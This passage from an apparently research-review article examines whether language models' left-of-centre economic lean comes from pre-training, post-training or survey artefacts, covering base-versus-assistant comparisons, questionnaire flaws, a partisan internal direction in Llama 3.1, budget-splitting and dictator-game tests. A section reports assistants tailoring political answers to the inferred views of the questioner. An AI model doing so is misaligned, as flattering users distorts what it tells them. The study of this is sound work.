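The models' own answers do not show this contrast between welfare and markets. Base models leaned left on both issues, but weakly, as they did on nearly every issue. The post-trained OLMo 2 models supported an expanded welfare state and opposed liberal economic policy. More one-sided examples could explain a stronger stance on welfare, but they explain the stance on markets less convincingly. A better explanation there is that post-training made a pattern from pre-training clearer.

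### What a correlation of 0.96 can establish

To compare models with documents, Ceron and colleagues put each statement from the voting advice applications to the models in six formulations and with 12 different instructions, and sampled every version 30 times. The stance on a statement is $r = (A-D)/(A+D)$, where $A$ and $D$ count the answers that agree and disagree. The score for a policy issue is then

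$$\frac{\sum_j |r_j|\,(a_j r_j)}{\sum_j |r_j|}$$

where $a_j$ is 1 if agreeing with statement $j$ supports the policy and -1 if it opposes it. The weights $|r_j|$ make consistent answers count for more. If a model scores 0.9 in favour of a policy on one statement and 0.1 against it on another, the plain average is 0.40, but the weighted score is (0.81 - 0.01)/1.0 = 0.80.

For OLMo 3, the models' scores correlated with the stances in their training data at 0.91 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The earlier version of the study found correlations of 0.88 to 0.91 for the OLMo 2 base model and 0.92 to 0.93 after post-training. Ceron and colleagues took this small increase as a sign that pre-training already encodes the political pattern.

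These numbers are less informative than they look, because each correlation covers only eight policy issues. With eight points, a correlation of 0.93 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.65 to 0.99, so the differences between stages could easily be due to chance. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the lean, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. If post-training multiplied every stance by five, the correlation with the documents would not change.

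The choice of issues creates a further problem. Support is the left-wing position on four of them and the right-wing position on the other four. If a model took the left-wing side of all eight with equal strength, whatever its training text contained, its scores would correlate with OLMo 2's main pre-training collection at 0.93, based on the published counts. A high correlation therefore mostly confirms that the model and the documents both lean left.

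The four pre-training collections are also too similar to tell apart this way. Their stances correlate with each other at between 0.93 and 0.997, so a model would match a collection it was not trained on almost as well as its own. However, the collections behind Falcon 2 and Pythia both differed significantly from both parts of OLMo 3's in the strength of their stances on liberal economic policy. Evidence that such differences predict which base model most opposes free markets would support the pre-training view much more strongly than a correlation across all issues can. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish causation and that they cannot fully separate a reinforced bias from more consistent answers.

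### Supreme Court cases

Researchers can also link a model's answers to documents by searching for text about the exact question the model is asked. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) did this in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data*, using a survey on 32 US Supreme Court cases. They searched pre-training collections for keywords from each case, had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the court's decision, and compared the average ratings with the answers of eight post-trained models.

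Two earlier-generation OLMo assistants had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with their pre-training collection. Neither correlated significantly with the American public's answers. This is better evidence than a correlation over eight issues, because it uses four times as many data points and the documents concern the same disputes as the questions.

Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation with OLMo's post-training data, but this gives the pre-training view only limited support because the SFT dataset had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases, and the preference dataset for only 10. With ten cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so the test could have missed a link as strong as the one with pre-training text. They mention the shortage of documents as a possible reason for the result.

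All eight models were assistants, so the study can't show how their answers changed after pre-training. Few of the cases concern economics. The closest include union organisers' access to private property and the independence of the federal consumer finance regulator.

### A partisan direction inside Llama 3.1

Both studies compare texts with answers but do not look inside the model. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examines the internal numbers of Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training.

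At each of its 32 layers, this model represents the text so far as a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A *direction* is a line through that space along which some property changes. To find a partisan direction, Tam took 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and looked for the weighted sum of these numbers that best separated Republican from Democratic tweets. At layer 18, the sum was higher for a random Republican tweet than for a random Democratic one about 93.5% of the time.

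Tam then gave both versions of the model 84 sentence openings and measured where each fell along this direction. The base model's scores ranged from -0.50 to 1.25 (standard deviation 0.235), and the assistant's from -0.01 to 0.39 (standard deviation 0.07). Post-training also made the text less partisan. Given the opening "Medicare for All would", the base model continued with "be a disaster for the American people", whereas the assistant described the proposal.

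To see what the scores were made of, Tam used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to rebuild the 4,096 numbers as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is called a *feature*, and researchers work out what it represents by reading the texts that activate it most. Tam's dictionary had 32,768 features, of which 64 could be active at once. Five of them clearly corresponded to partisan policy talk, such as attacks on President Biden or advocacy for progressive laws. They were active on some prompts in the base model and on none of the 84 in the assistant. (A feature also reads zero if it is merely weaker than the top 64, so this does not prove that the content had gone.)

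The assistant's average score was 0.169, slightly on the Republican side, although its answers were balanced. Most of that score came from a constant that reflected the average congressional tweet. The feature that contributed most responds to formal text with numbered points, which happened to be more common in Republican tweets. A position along the direction therefore does not measure a stance on policy.

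Finally, Tam pushed the internal numbers along individual features while the models generated text. The base model's text became partisan in the expected direction, and the assistant's stayed balanced. Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place but cuts its connection to the output. "Cuts" is probably too strong, because pushing the same assistant along the whole direction reversed its stances in Tam's earlier work. Pushing a single policy feature also had a smaller effect, moving the partisan score by at most 1.46 points, compared with up to 12 for a push along the whole direction.

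The evidence that the structure survives from pre-training is also incomplete. Tam found the direction in the assistant and then applied it to the base model, so the base model's scores have no firm partisan meaning, as Tam acknowledges in a footnote. The pushing experiment partly addresses this problem, because pushing the features did produce partisan text in the base model. Fitting a separate direction to the base model would be a better test.

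The base model wrote like a conservative about Medicare and like a progressive about abortion, and it adopted the voice of whichever think tank or campaign group the prompt named. So even if the structure does come from pre-training, it isn't a left-wing lean. Tam's results support the claim that post-training changes how a model expresses what it has learned about politics, but they don't show that pre-training favours one side.

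### Other traces of pre-training

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a base model's preferences survives post-training. They asked OLMo 3 7B to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, 30 times each. They then placed each choice in 30 everyday situations, for example asking which butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. A bias is *deep* if the model's favourite answer recurs in the new situations and *shallow* if it depends on the original wording.

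The base model had deep biases on 9.8% of the questions and shallow ones on 8.0%. These shares rose to 10.8% and 25.0% after SFT, and to 12.6% and 38.9% after all the post-training stages. Post-training therefore mostly added shallow biases, which depended on the wording. The deepest biases after SFT were the most likely to match the base model's favourite answer, at 62%, compared with 21% for the shallowest.

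This evidence concerns subjects such as butterflies rather than tax policy, and 38% of the deepest biases still did not match the base model's favourite. But the method would transfer well to economic policy. If an assistant favours a wealth tax both in a questionnaire and when helping a town treasurer draft a memo, that preference is more likely to come from pre-training than one that appears only in the questionnaire.

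*On the Political Fairness of Multilingual Large Language Models* compares translations of speeches by different political parties. It finds that an assistant's translation quality correlates with its base model's *perplexity* on the speeches, which measures how poorly the model predicts them and is higher for unfamiliar text. It concludes that post-training hardly affects this bias. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) argues that biases from instruction tuning are easy to explain and control, while those from pre-training are much more deeply hidden. However, both papers concern how well a model handles a party's language, and a model could translate a socialist's speech perfectly while taking positions against all its proposals.

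Pre-training text can also carry political influence that no AI developer chose. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, Waight, Yang and colleagues point out that people produce training text under particular social and political conditions, and argue that this helps explain why a model can answer the same political question differently in two languages. State control of the media is a stronger force than an imbalance in web text about welfare, but both affect a model's answers through the documents it is trained on.

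### Where the two views conflict

Some of the disagreement is about words. If a base model already leans left and its assistant leans further left, as with Llama 3.1 70B, one side can stress the increase and the other the starting point. The real conflict is over what determines the direction. Let $L(P)$ be the lean that a model learns from pre-training $P$. If post-training $T$ creates a lean of its own, the assistant's stance is roughly

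$$S(P,T) = L(P) + c(T)$$

where $c(T)$ is the same for any base model. If post-training only changes the expression, the stance is closer to

$$S(P,T) = k(T)\,L(P)$$

where $k(T)$ is positive, above 1 when post-training amplifies the lean and below 1 when it mutes it.

The two formulas differ most where a base model is to the right of centre. Suppose a base model scores -0.05 on welfare and 0.10 on trade, where negative scores are left-wing. Adding -0.30 gives -0.35 and -0.20, so both stances end up on the left. Multiplying by five gives -0.25 and 0.50, so trade moves further right. Researchers could look for this in existing matched pairs by reporting each economic issue separately, if the base model's scores are reliable enough to show which side it starts on.

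The evidence so far is mixed. The OLMo 2 models stayed close to neutral on law and order after post-training, while their stances on other issues became clearer. That fits multiplication, which would leave a neutral model neutral. The results on geopolitics fit addition better, because Qwen 2.5 had no measurable preference for China as a base model and a strong one as an assistant. Bladon and Bent argue that this rules out the simplest pre-training explanation, in which Chinese text directly produces answers that favour China, because their test could clearly detect such a preference in the assistant. They concede that base models may have latent biases that multiple-choice questions do not bring out. Rozado's right-leaning version of GPT-3.5 shows that openly political fine-tuning can reverse a lean, which no positive multiplier can do. The expression view is therefore plausible only for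 ordinary post-training, where few examples are political.

The most direct test of this view is still to give identical post-training to base models whose pre-training text differs politically. To test the economic lean, researchers could use two collections of text that are the same except that one has a more even balance of left and right material on taxes, welfare and regulation. If the rebalanced text reduced the assistant's lean without removing it, they could use the size of the reduction to estimate how much each stage contributes. Ceron and colleagues suggest a related remedy, which is to remove heavily political text before pre-training.

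Xu and colleagues note that pre-training a model from scratch is expensive, and that researchers have usually continued training an existing model on partisan text instead. This method can show that text changes a model's stances, but it can't show what the original pre-training data contributed, because the existing model was already trained on a full collection of ordinary web text.

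## The view that the shift comes from how models answer surveys

A model's survey score depends on which positions the model takes and whether it answers at all, and post-training changes both. On the sceptical view, much of the measured shift to the left comes from the change in whether models answer. The base model produces noise that averages out near zero, while the assistant gives clear answers that a researcher can score.

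Suppose a model responds to the content of a question a share $q$ of the time and otherwise picks an answer at random. If its answers lean by $s$ when it responds to the content, the survey measures roughly $q \times s$. A base model with $s = -0.40$ and $q = 0.2$ would score -0.08. If post-training raises $q$ to 0.9 without changing $s$, the score becomes -0.36. A researcher would report a shift of -0.28, although the model's positions had not changed.

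This view is close to the idea that post-training brings out a lean from pre-training, but its prediction is stronger. If the base model looks neutral only because the questionnaire fails to measure its lean, a better way of asking should reveal the full lean before any post-training.

### Base models that do not answer the question

The clearest failure is the base version of Mistral Nemo, which Aldahoul and colleagues dropped because it always chose the first option. When its answers are averaged over both orders of "Support" and "Oppose", they cancel out and the model looks perfectly centrist. With only one order, its score would depend on how many questions had "Support" as the liberal answer.

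OLMo 7B, an earlier relative of OLMo 3, tended to answer "no" whatever the statement, rather than take a consistent position. In the Swiss test by Haller and colleagues, its base version answered "no" all 1,222 times. The test used seven statements, each repeated after the questionnaire answers of up to 192 different politicians. A model that always answers "no" rejects both the free market and redistribution, so it looks left-wing on one statement and right-wing on the other. The assistant version did little better, answering "yes" 66 times. The length of the prompt was partly responsible, because the base model no longer always answered "no" when the researchers removed some of the examples.

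Faulborn and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 2 7B was on the left under one wording of the request and on the right under the other, while its assistant version stayed on the left under both.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) measured the entropy of base models' answers, which is highest when a model gives every option the same probability. Entropy rose with model size, and the larger models often came close to the maximum regardless of the question or how Americans had answered it. A model that gives every option the same probability scores zero on any balanced left-right scale.

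Scoring the answers adds more noise. When Rozado had GPT-3.5 match base models' replies to the options on a test, it agreed with human raters only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.41). Random labelling errors also pull a score towards zero.

The Swiss test comes closest to a fair comparison because its 60 example answers show the base model what kind of reply to give. The table shows how much each version of Llama 3.1 overestimated support for three statements among Swiss members of parliament, in percentage points. The standard errors are just under 4 points.

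| Statement | 8B base | 8B assistant | 70B base | 70B assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits from a free market in the long term | 6.9 | -6.9 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| The state should redistribute income and wealth | 9.5 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Stronger environmental protection, even if it limits growth | 13.1 | 30.6 | 4.5 | 10.8 |

The models did not show a general move to the left on the two plainly economic statements. The smaller model moved left on the free market and right on redistribution, while the larger one moved slightly right on the free market and slightly left on redistribution. Only support for environmental protection rose in both models.

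This is the best evidence for the sceptical view, but it isn't decisive. The examples also show the model whose answers to predict, and a model that predicts politicians well will match their average regardless of what it would answer by default. Post-training made Llama 70B much better at predicting the politicians' answers, raising its accuracy on the free-market statement from 60.9% to 95.5%. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that a low score with examples doesn't rule out a lean without them. The base models also didn't show the hidden left-wing lean that the strong form of the sceptical view implies, at least on the free market.

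The answers became much more definite after post-training. Across all the predictions, the average probability of "yes" from Llama 70B hardly moved (55.2% before post-training, 50.4% after), but its standard deviation rose from 9 to 41 percentage points. The base model's probabilities stayed near 50%, while the assistant usually put almost all the probability on one answer. Staying near 50% left the base model little room to change its answers, which also explains why its scores varied by only 4.3 points when the researchers reworded a statement, compared with 14.5 for the assistant.

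### Weaknesses of the questionnaires

Even a model that answers every question can get a misleading score from a poor questionnaire. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) argued this about the Political Compass Test in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They found that most earlier studies had forced models to choose one of the test's options, for example by telling them they had to. Models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced. Their answers also changed with how they were forced, with small rewordings, and when they could write freely. Later studies therefore used several wordings, often the same ones.

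In one economic example, GPT-3.5 agreed with both the World Values Survey statement on government responsibility, a left-wing answer, and the Political Compass statement that people who can work but refuse to should not expect support from society, a right-wing one. Faulborn and colleagues attribute the opposite results to how the statements frame the issue. A simple tendency to agree would also produce both answers, as would the fairly common opinion that the state should provide for people who are willing to work. Two answers are too few to tell which explanation is right, but they show that a model's apparent view of the welfare state can depend on which questionnaire a researcher picks.

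In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) further trained each of four small assistants on eight datasets, one of political text and one of neutral text for each of four tasks, such as summarizing documents or answering questions. They then gave the models the test under ten wordings and several generation settings, which produced 2,693 completed tests.

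Neutral text significantly changed the economic score in 11 of 16 cases, the same number as political text. Kamal and colleagues argue that this casts doubt on the test, because people don't change their political answers after reading mathematical formulae.

The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds because further training alters a model's weights, so its political answers may really have changed, even if nobody intended it. The count also covers only whether a score changed significantly, so political text could still have moved scores further than neutral text did, or more consistently in one direction. And because all four models were assistants from the start, the experiment does not measure the step from base model to assistant. Its practical lesson is that researchers who say left-leaning examples moved a model's score should first show that neutral examples don't move it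 just as far.

Bernardelle and colleagues defend the Political Compass Test as a consistent way to compare many models, though they accept that its fixed options miss much of what a model might write. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) provide some support for the test on economics. For *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, they gave 26 assistants the test and two similar quizzes, SapplyValues and 8Values. The Political Compass economic scores correlated with those from the other two at 0.91 and 0.92.

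The test's libertarian-authoritarian axis did much worse. Its correlation with the SapplyValues measure of authority was 0.03, and it tracked cultural progressivism instead. The economic axis is therefore more trustworthy, although three online quizzes with similar questions could share the same faults.

### Neutral answers and refusals

Post-training also makes models less likely to take sides. For *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries. Models had to identify the position in each post and then support it, oppose it, stay neutral or answer "not sure". In all three matched pairs, neutral answers became much more common after post-training.

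| Model | Neutral answers (base, tuned) | Consistency, all answers (base, tuned) | Consistency without neutral and "not sure" (base, tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1%, 22.1% | 60.8%, 49.5% | 67.8%, 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0%, 11.4% | 56.9%, 61.7% | 70.1%, 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.1%, 16.2% | 56.5%, 54.2% | 63.0%, 70.3% |

The consistency figures that Osman and colleagues call "agreement" measure whether a model gives the same answer to a post under five wordings of the question, not whether it agrees with the politician. Gemma became less consistent overall, but not when the researchers excluded neutral and "not sure" answers. Much of its new inconsistency therefore came from switching between neutrality and a position, rather than between support and opposition.

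More neutral answers pull a stance score towards zero, and Gemma's figures show by how much. Take 1,000 answers, half to left-wing statements and half to right-wing ones, so that the score is simply the share of right-wing answers minus the share of left-wing ones. Suppose that the answers taking a side always divide in a made-up ratio of 12 to 7. With 31 neutral answers, as for the base model, 612 are on the left and 357 on the right, and the score is

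$$\frac{357-612}{1000} = -0.255$$

With 221 neutral answers, as for the assistant, 492 are on the left and 287 on the right, and the score shrinks by a fifth:

$$\frac{287-492}{1000} = -0.205$$

When neutral answers increase evenly like this, they hide part of a leftward shift and cannot create one, but an uneven increase can create the appearance of one. If all 190 additional neutral answers had replaced right-wing ones, there would be 612 left-wing answers and 167 right-wing ones, for a score of -0.445. The model would appear to have moved sharply left without giving any new left-wing answers. Researchers can check for this by separately reporting how often a model stays neutral on left-wing and right-wing statements. Osman and colleagues do not give that breakdown for their matched pairs, and their posts cover far more than economics.

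The format of the question also affects how neutral models' answers are. When Aldahoul and colleagues told assistants to answer "as an LLM" instead of as a voter, several declined to take positions. Osman and colleagues had two people examine 30 posts on which Gemma's multiple-choice answers and written replies disagreed. All five refusals they found were in multiple-choice answers. A more common cause of disagreement was a hedged opinion in the written reply, which one method might count as support and another as neutral.

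### The same assistant in different contexts

Models' answers may depend on who seems to be asking, as well as on the form of the question. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel asked six assistants identical questions and changed only a short introduction. With no introduction, the assistants' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70% to 77% of the 500 most divisive survey questions. That figure fell to between 14% and 43% when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

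The shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left, measured by how closely the answers matched each party's. This may be partly because the assistants had less room to move left, and partly because they already treated an unidentified questioner as left-leaning. When asked what the questioner wanted to hear on 30 of the questions, the assistants chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time for an unidentified questioner, 87% for a declared progressive and 19% for a declared conservative. They usually described the unidentified questioner as a researcher, pollster or academic.

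Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that surveys partly measure how an assistant adapts to its presumed audience. They still regard the default lean as more than an artefact, and most of their evidence fits a model that leans left and also adapts. An assistant's guess about what the questioner wants might also just repeat the answer it was already going to give. Because they tested no base models, their experiment can't show how much of the shift during post-training comes from adapting to the audience.

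Instructions can move the answers even further. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven assistants system prompts describing 12 political characters, from moderates to a revolutionary who regards all wealth as theft, and a baseline prompt with no character. The choice of prompt explained about 88% of the variance in economic scores, compared with 2.5% for the choice of assistant.

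Sakhawat and colleagues found almost the reverse. In their test of seven assistants, the choice of assistant explained 96.9% of the variance in Political Compass economic scores, and the wording of the prompt explained 0.5%. The two results are compatible because Sakhawat and colleagues only reworded the request, whereas Bućan and colleagues changed the character the assistant played, and a factor's share of variance depends on how widely the experiment varies it. Bućan and colleagues concede that the 88% share for characters is partly a result of choosing extreme ones, but argue that the low share for assistants is a real finding. That is only partly true, because the shares cannot total more than 100%, so the characters' share left at most 12% for the assistants.

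The language of the prompt is a milder kind of context. *Clash of Languages* (2026) attributes 62% of the systematic variance in models' political text to language and its interactions with model and topic. The share was 69.5% when refusals were excluded, so refusals do not explain the effect. Systematic variance excludes variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. Language on its own accounted for about 1% of the total variance.

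Context can influence a model's economic answers even when it contains no political instruction. In February 2026, Imas published *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, which describes an experiment run with Andy Hall and Jeremy Nguyen. Across 3,680 sessions, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro that each was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarize a technical document. In half the sessions, a manager accepted the work quickly, and in the other half, the manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The researchers also varied the workers' pay, the manager's tone and whether poor performers faced replacement. Each model then completed a political survey on a scale from 1 to 7.

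After the repetitive work, the models' answers expressed less faith in the economic and political system. The largest change was in support for the statement that society needs radical restructuring. Pay and the manager's tone made no large difference. Sonnet was the only model that also gave more support to redistribution and trade unions.

The changes were small, about 2% to 5% of the scale. Imas emphasizes that they look larger in standardized terms, up to 0.6 standard deviations for Sonnet, but a standardized effect can be large simply because a model gives nearly the same answers in every session. Imas also notes that the models may have been playing a mistreated worker, and that some of their writing showed they recognized the situation as a test. Even so, the models' weights were the same in both kinds of session, so only the conversation can explain the difference in answers.

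By comparison, the assistants furthest to the left in the study by Faulborn and colleagues were about halfway from the centre to the extreme, or a quarter of the whole scale. Incidental context like tedious work has too weak an effect to explain a lean that large. A user who says they are conservative, or an instruction to play a political character, can reverse such a lean, but ordinary surveys include neither.

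### Which findings survive

Random answers can make a base model look neutral, but they cannot make assistants from many developers lean the same way. The finding that assistants give left-of-centre answers to survey questions by default therefore still holds. Aldahoul and colleagues reworded their instructions in several ways, and also tried no longer telling the models to answer as an American voter. In both cases the new answers agreed with the originals at a kappa of about 0.7. For a model that supports half of the policies and opposes the other half, that means about 85% of its answers stayed the same. The answers are less stable than the "essentially invariant" positions that Aldahoul and colleagues describe, but too stable for the lean to be an accident of wording. The kappa figure covers only the 33 of 43 assistants that took a position on at least half the questions under every wording,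 so it leaves out those most inclined to decline.

Several matched pairs also shift left after post-training when the question format changes. The three pairs that Aldahoul and colleagues kept all moved left in a test that reversed the order of the options. Faulborn and colleagues found the assistants further left than their base models under a range of introductory phrases, nearly all of which allowed a free written answer. Potter and colleagues collected open replies about the good sides of the candidates' policies, and the gap in positive wording in favour of Biden rose from 0.070 in base models to 0.159 in assistants. This result does not depend on a multiple-choice format, though base models would also show a smaller gap if their replies drifted off the subject.

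The size of the shift is much less certain. Sakhawat and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 by taking the most probable of the permitted answers, which avoids the problem of base models rambling. Economic scores moved left on all three quizzes for both model sizes, but by very different amounts.

| Model | Political Compass (-10 to 10, left is negative) | 8Values (0 to 100, left is high) |
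|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | -0.62 to -0.99 | 41.0 to 62.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | -0.49 to -4.24 | 50.6 to 66.0 |

The larger model moved ten times as far as the smaller one on the Political Compass Test, but the smaller model moved further on 8Values. A claim that post-training shifts one model more than another therefore requires results from more than one questionnaire.

This view most weakens the claim that base models are politically centrist, because a score near zero may reflect no position at all. The claim is most credible for models such as Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3, whose answers stayed mostly the same when the order of the options changed. For the older base models whose position changed with the phrasing, a near-zero average is not evidence of what pre-training taught them. Without a reliable score for the base model, researchers can see that the assistant leans left but not how far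 post-training moved it.

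## The direction of the lean on taxes, welfare, regulation and large firms

A model can score left of centre on the economic axis without being on the left on every economic issue. Assistants' answers to American survey questions are well to the left on welfare and government spending, but apparently not on taxes. There is hardly any evidence on large firms.

Most results on single issues come from models that have already been post-trained, so they cannot show whether post-training shifted the models' positions. Few researchers have reported issue-by-issue comparisons of the same model before and after post-training.

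### Taxes, spending and welfare

Aldahoul and colleagues report the largest set of results by issue, all for finished assistants. They asked 43 models the CES questions and excluded four from the issue scores because they refused too often, gave unstable answers or let the order of the options influence their choices. They scored each issue on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican.

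| Issue | Median voter | Most common assistant scores |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare (2022) | 0.39 | -0.21 (32 of 39 assistants) |
| Government spending (2022) | 0.25 | -0.24 (29 of 39 assistants) |
| Welfare and housing (2024) | 0.27 | -0.41 and -0.06 |
| Taxes (2024) | 0.08 | 0.08 and 0.71 |

On government spending, 36 of the 39 assistants were to the left of the average strong Democrat. A model can be to the left of that average without taking any position that most strong Democrats reject. For example, if 80% of strong Democrats support each of five spending proposals, the average strong Democrat supports four, so a model that supports all five is further left. The identical scores of 29 assistants suggest that something like this happened, with most of them giving the same liberal answers to a short list of questions.

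The pattern is different on taxes, where about 15 assistants have exactly the median voter's score and roughly ten more are at 0.71, much closer to strong Republicans than to strong Democrats. Only a handful are to the left of strong Democrats, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro at -0.32. Most models fall between the two parties on taxes, as Aldahoul and colleagues write, but the median voter is almost at the Democratic end of this scale, so compared with voters most of the assistants are in the centre or on the right.

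The tax scores should be checked against the raw answers before anyone calls assistants conservative on taxes. The researchers fit a separate scale for each issue, using the combination of answers that varies most between respondents. With few questions, that combination may have little to do with party. On Supreme Court topics, for example, the median voter scores 0.98, almost the same as the average strong Republican, which is hard to believe. Where the two parties barely differ, small differences in answers also produce large scores, which may be why one assistant scores 4.41 on cultural issues.

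Three of the 39 assistants, Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, are the tuned versions in the matched pairs that moved left overall. All three score -0.24 on government spending. On taxes, Falcon and Llama are level with the median voter and Qwen scores 0.71. The base models answered the same questions, so the researchers could calculate their scores on each issue, but they published only the overall scores. Without the issue scores, readers can't tell whether these pairs moved left on spending or moved at all on taxes.

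Results from other matched comparisons are mixed. The OLMo 2 models leaned weakly towards a larger welfare state before post-training and clearly supported one afterwards. But in the Swiss test by Haller and colleagues, post-training did not change either Llama model's estimated support for redistribution by more than the margin of error.

Aldahoul and colleagues also took 1,019 of people's political conversations with ChatGPT, put the users' questions to assistants from five other developers, and had three further models label each answer as liberal, conservative or neutral. Most answers were neutral. Liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones by 6 percentage points for the original ChatGPT models, by 7 for Grok 4.1 Fast and by 24 for Mistral Large 3, with the other three in between. On economic inequality and free education, the original answer was typically neutral, while most of the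 other assistants gave liberal ones. The lean on these subjects therefore appears in ordinary use as well as in questionnaires. Its size is uncertain because the three labelling models agreed only modestly (average kappa of 0.38) and may lean left themselves.

### Dividing a budget

Dividing a fixed budget forces a model to prioritise some programmes over others, while yes-or-no questions let it support them all. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, told four finished assistants to act as public policy experts and divide the national social budgets of Spain and Germany between 12 areas. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 each did this six times per country.

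The assistants gave pensions about a third of their real share and housing about four times its real share. Part of the gap arises because the two sets of figures cover different spending. The 12 areas include education, justice, the environment and migration, while the real figures, from the OECD and Eurostat, cover a narrower range of social spending. Anything the assistants gave to education therefore lowered their share for pensions. The last two columns avoid this problem by counting only the five areas that appear in both lists.

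| Area | Assistants, whole budget | Real budgets (approximate) | Assistants, five areas only | Real budgets, five areas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 14.7% | 42.5% | 25% | 49% |
| Health | 18.6% | 27.5% | 31% | 32% |
| Family | 5.9% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5.5% | 19% | 6% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 2% | 15% | 2% |

By this count, health and family spending no longer fall short. Pensions still get only half their real share, and employment and housing exceed theirs by more than before.

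Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán argue that a left-right lean cannot explain this pattern, because a left-leaning model might be expected to protect pensions. They suggest that the assistants follow public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pension commitments that governments made decades ago. The prompt may also have contributed, because it mentioned the housing crisis and youth unemployment in Spain and housing shortages in German cities. It also mentioned ageing in both countries, but this did not have the same effect.

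The assistants' budgets differed widely. For Spain, Claude gave pensions 25.6% of the budget and GPT-4o gave them 7.9%. Because the prompt fixed the total, the experiment can't show whether any of them would spend more or less overall, the question that most clearly divides left from right.

### Dividing a pot of money

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test of attitudes to equality from experimental economics. They had ten finished open-weight assistants play a *dictator game*, in which Player A offers Player B a share $p$ of a pot of money. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so B cannot punish a low offer and a purely selfish A offers nothing.

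Most of the assistants offered close to half of the pot. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered close to nothing. The size of the pot made no meaningful difference.

To compare the assistants with people, Cook and colleagues estimated how much each one acted as if it disliked inequality. For offers of up to half the pot, the value of an offer to Player A is

$$v(p) = (1-p) - \alpha(1-2p)$$

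The first term is the money A keeps. The second is a penalty for ending up with more than B, and $\alpha$ is its weight. Collecting the terms in $p$ gives

$$v(p) = (1-\alpha) + (2\alpha - 1)\,p$$

If $\alpha$ is below 0.5, every increase in the offer lowers its value, so the best offer is zero. Above 0.5, the value rises with the offer until the split is equal. The estimates are between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the assistants and about 0.17 for Maverick. Gemma has no estimate because its answers never varied. Cook and colleagues cite a figure of about 0.4 for people.

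This preference for equality depended on the assistant's role. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1% of the pot when it advised Player A, but offered about 44% when it played Player A in a third-person scenario. Llama 4 Scout changed in the same way. Offers also became more selfish when the researchers presented the decision as a currency exchange instead of a division of resources.

Equal splits are therefore weak evidence of an assistant's views on economic policy. A person can share a windfall equally with a stranger and still oppose a wealth tax, and an assistant that shares its own pot but advises others to keep theirs doesn't have a consistent view of redistribution. In explaining their choices, the assistants often mentioned fairness and the academic literature on these games, so some of them may have been repeating what they had read about how people play them.

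### What models weigh in macroeconomic policy

Few policies have only good effects, so a model's view of a policy depends on which effects it weighs most heavily. *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) measures these weights with a *conjoint experiment*, a method political scientists use to separate the reasons behind a choice. The researcher describes an option by several features and varies them independently. Each feature appears equally often with every combination of the others, so the difference in average scores with and without a feature shows how much that feature matters.

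Chupilkin's scenarios covered five policies: a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate decision, trade liberalization, a tax reform and a regulatory reform. Each policy came with forecasts for seven outcomes, each either high or low, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations per policy and 640 scenarios in all. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI assistant, scored each scenario 100 times in the role of the responsible minister or central banker, from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt). Four other finished assistants, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, scored only the fiscal stimulus.

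| Forecast | Effect on score, GPT-4o mini, all policies | Range across five assistants, fiscal stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| High unemployment | -15.9 | -12.1 to -41.7 |
| More environmental harm | -14.5 | -6.8 to -22.6 |
| Higher inequality | -14.3 | -9.2 to -17.4 |
| Higher risk of bank stress | -12.7 | -6.7 to -15.0 |
| High public debt | -9.0 | -5.8 to -17.7 |
| High inflation | -7.1 | -1.7 to -11.9 |
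| High growth | +2.9 | -0.9 to +6.3 |

Unemployment had the largest effect in all five assistants, and growth and inflation had the smallest on average. The order of the factors in between varied somewhat, with GPT-4o giving debt slightly more weight than inequality. Chupilkin concludes that the assistants are left of centre on economic policy.

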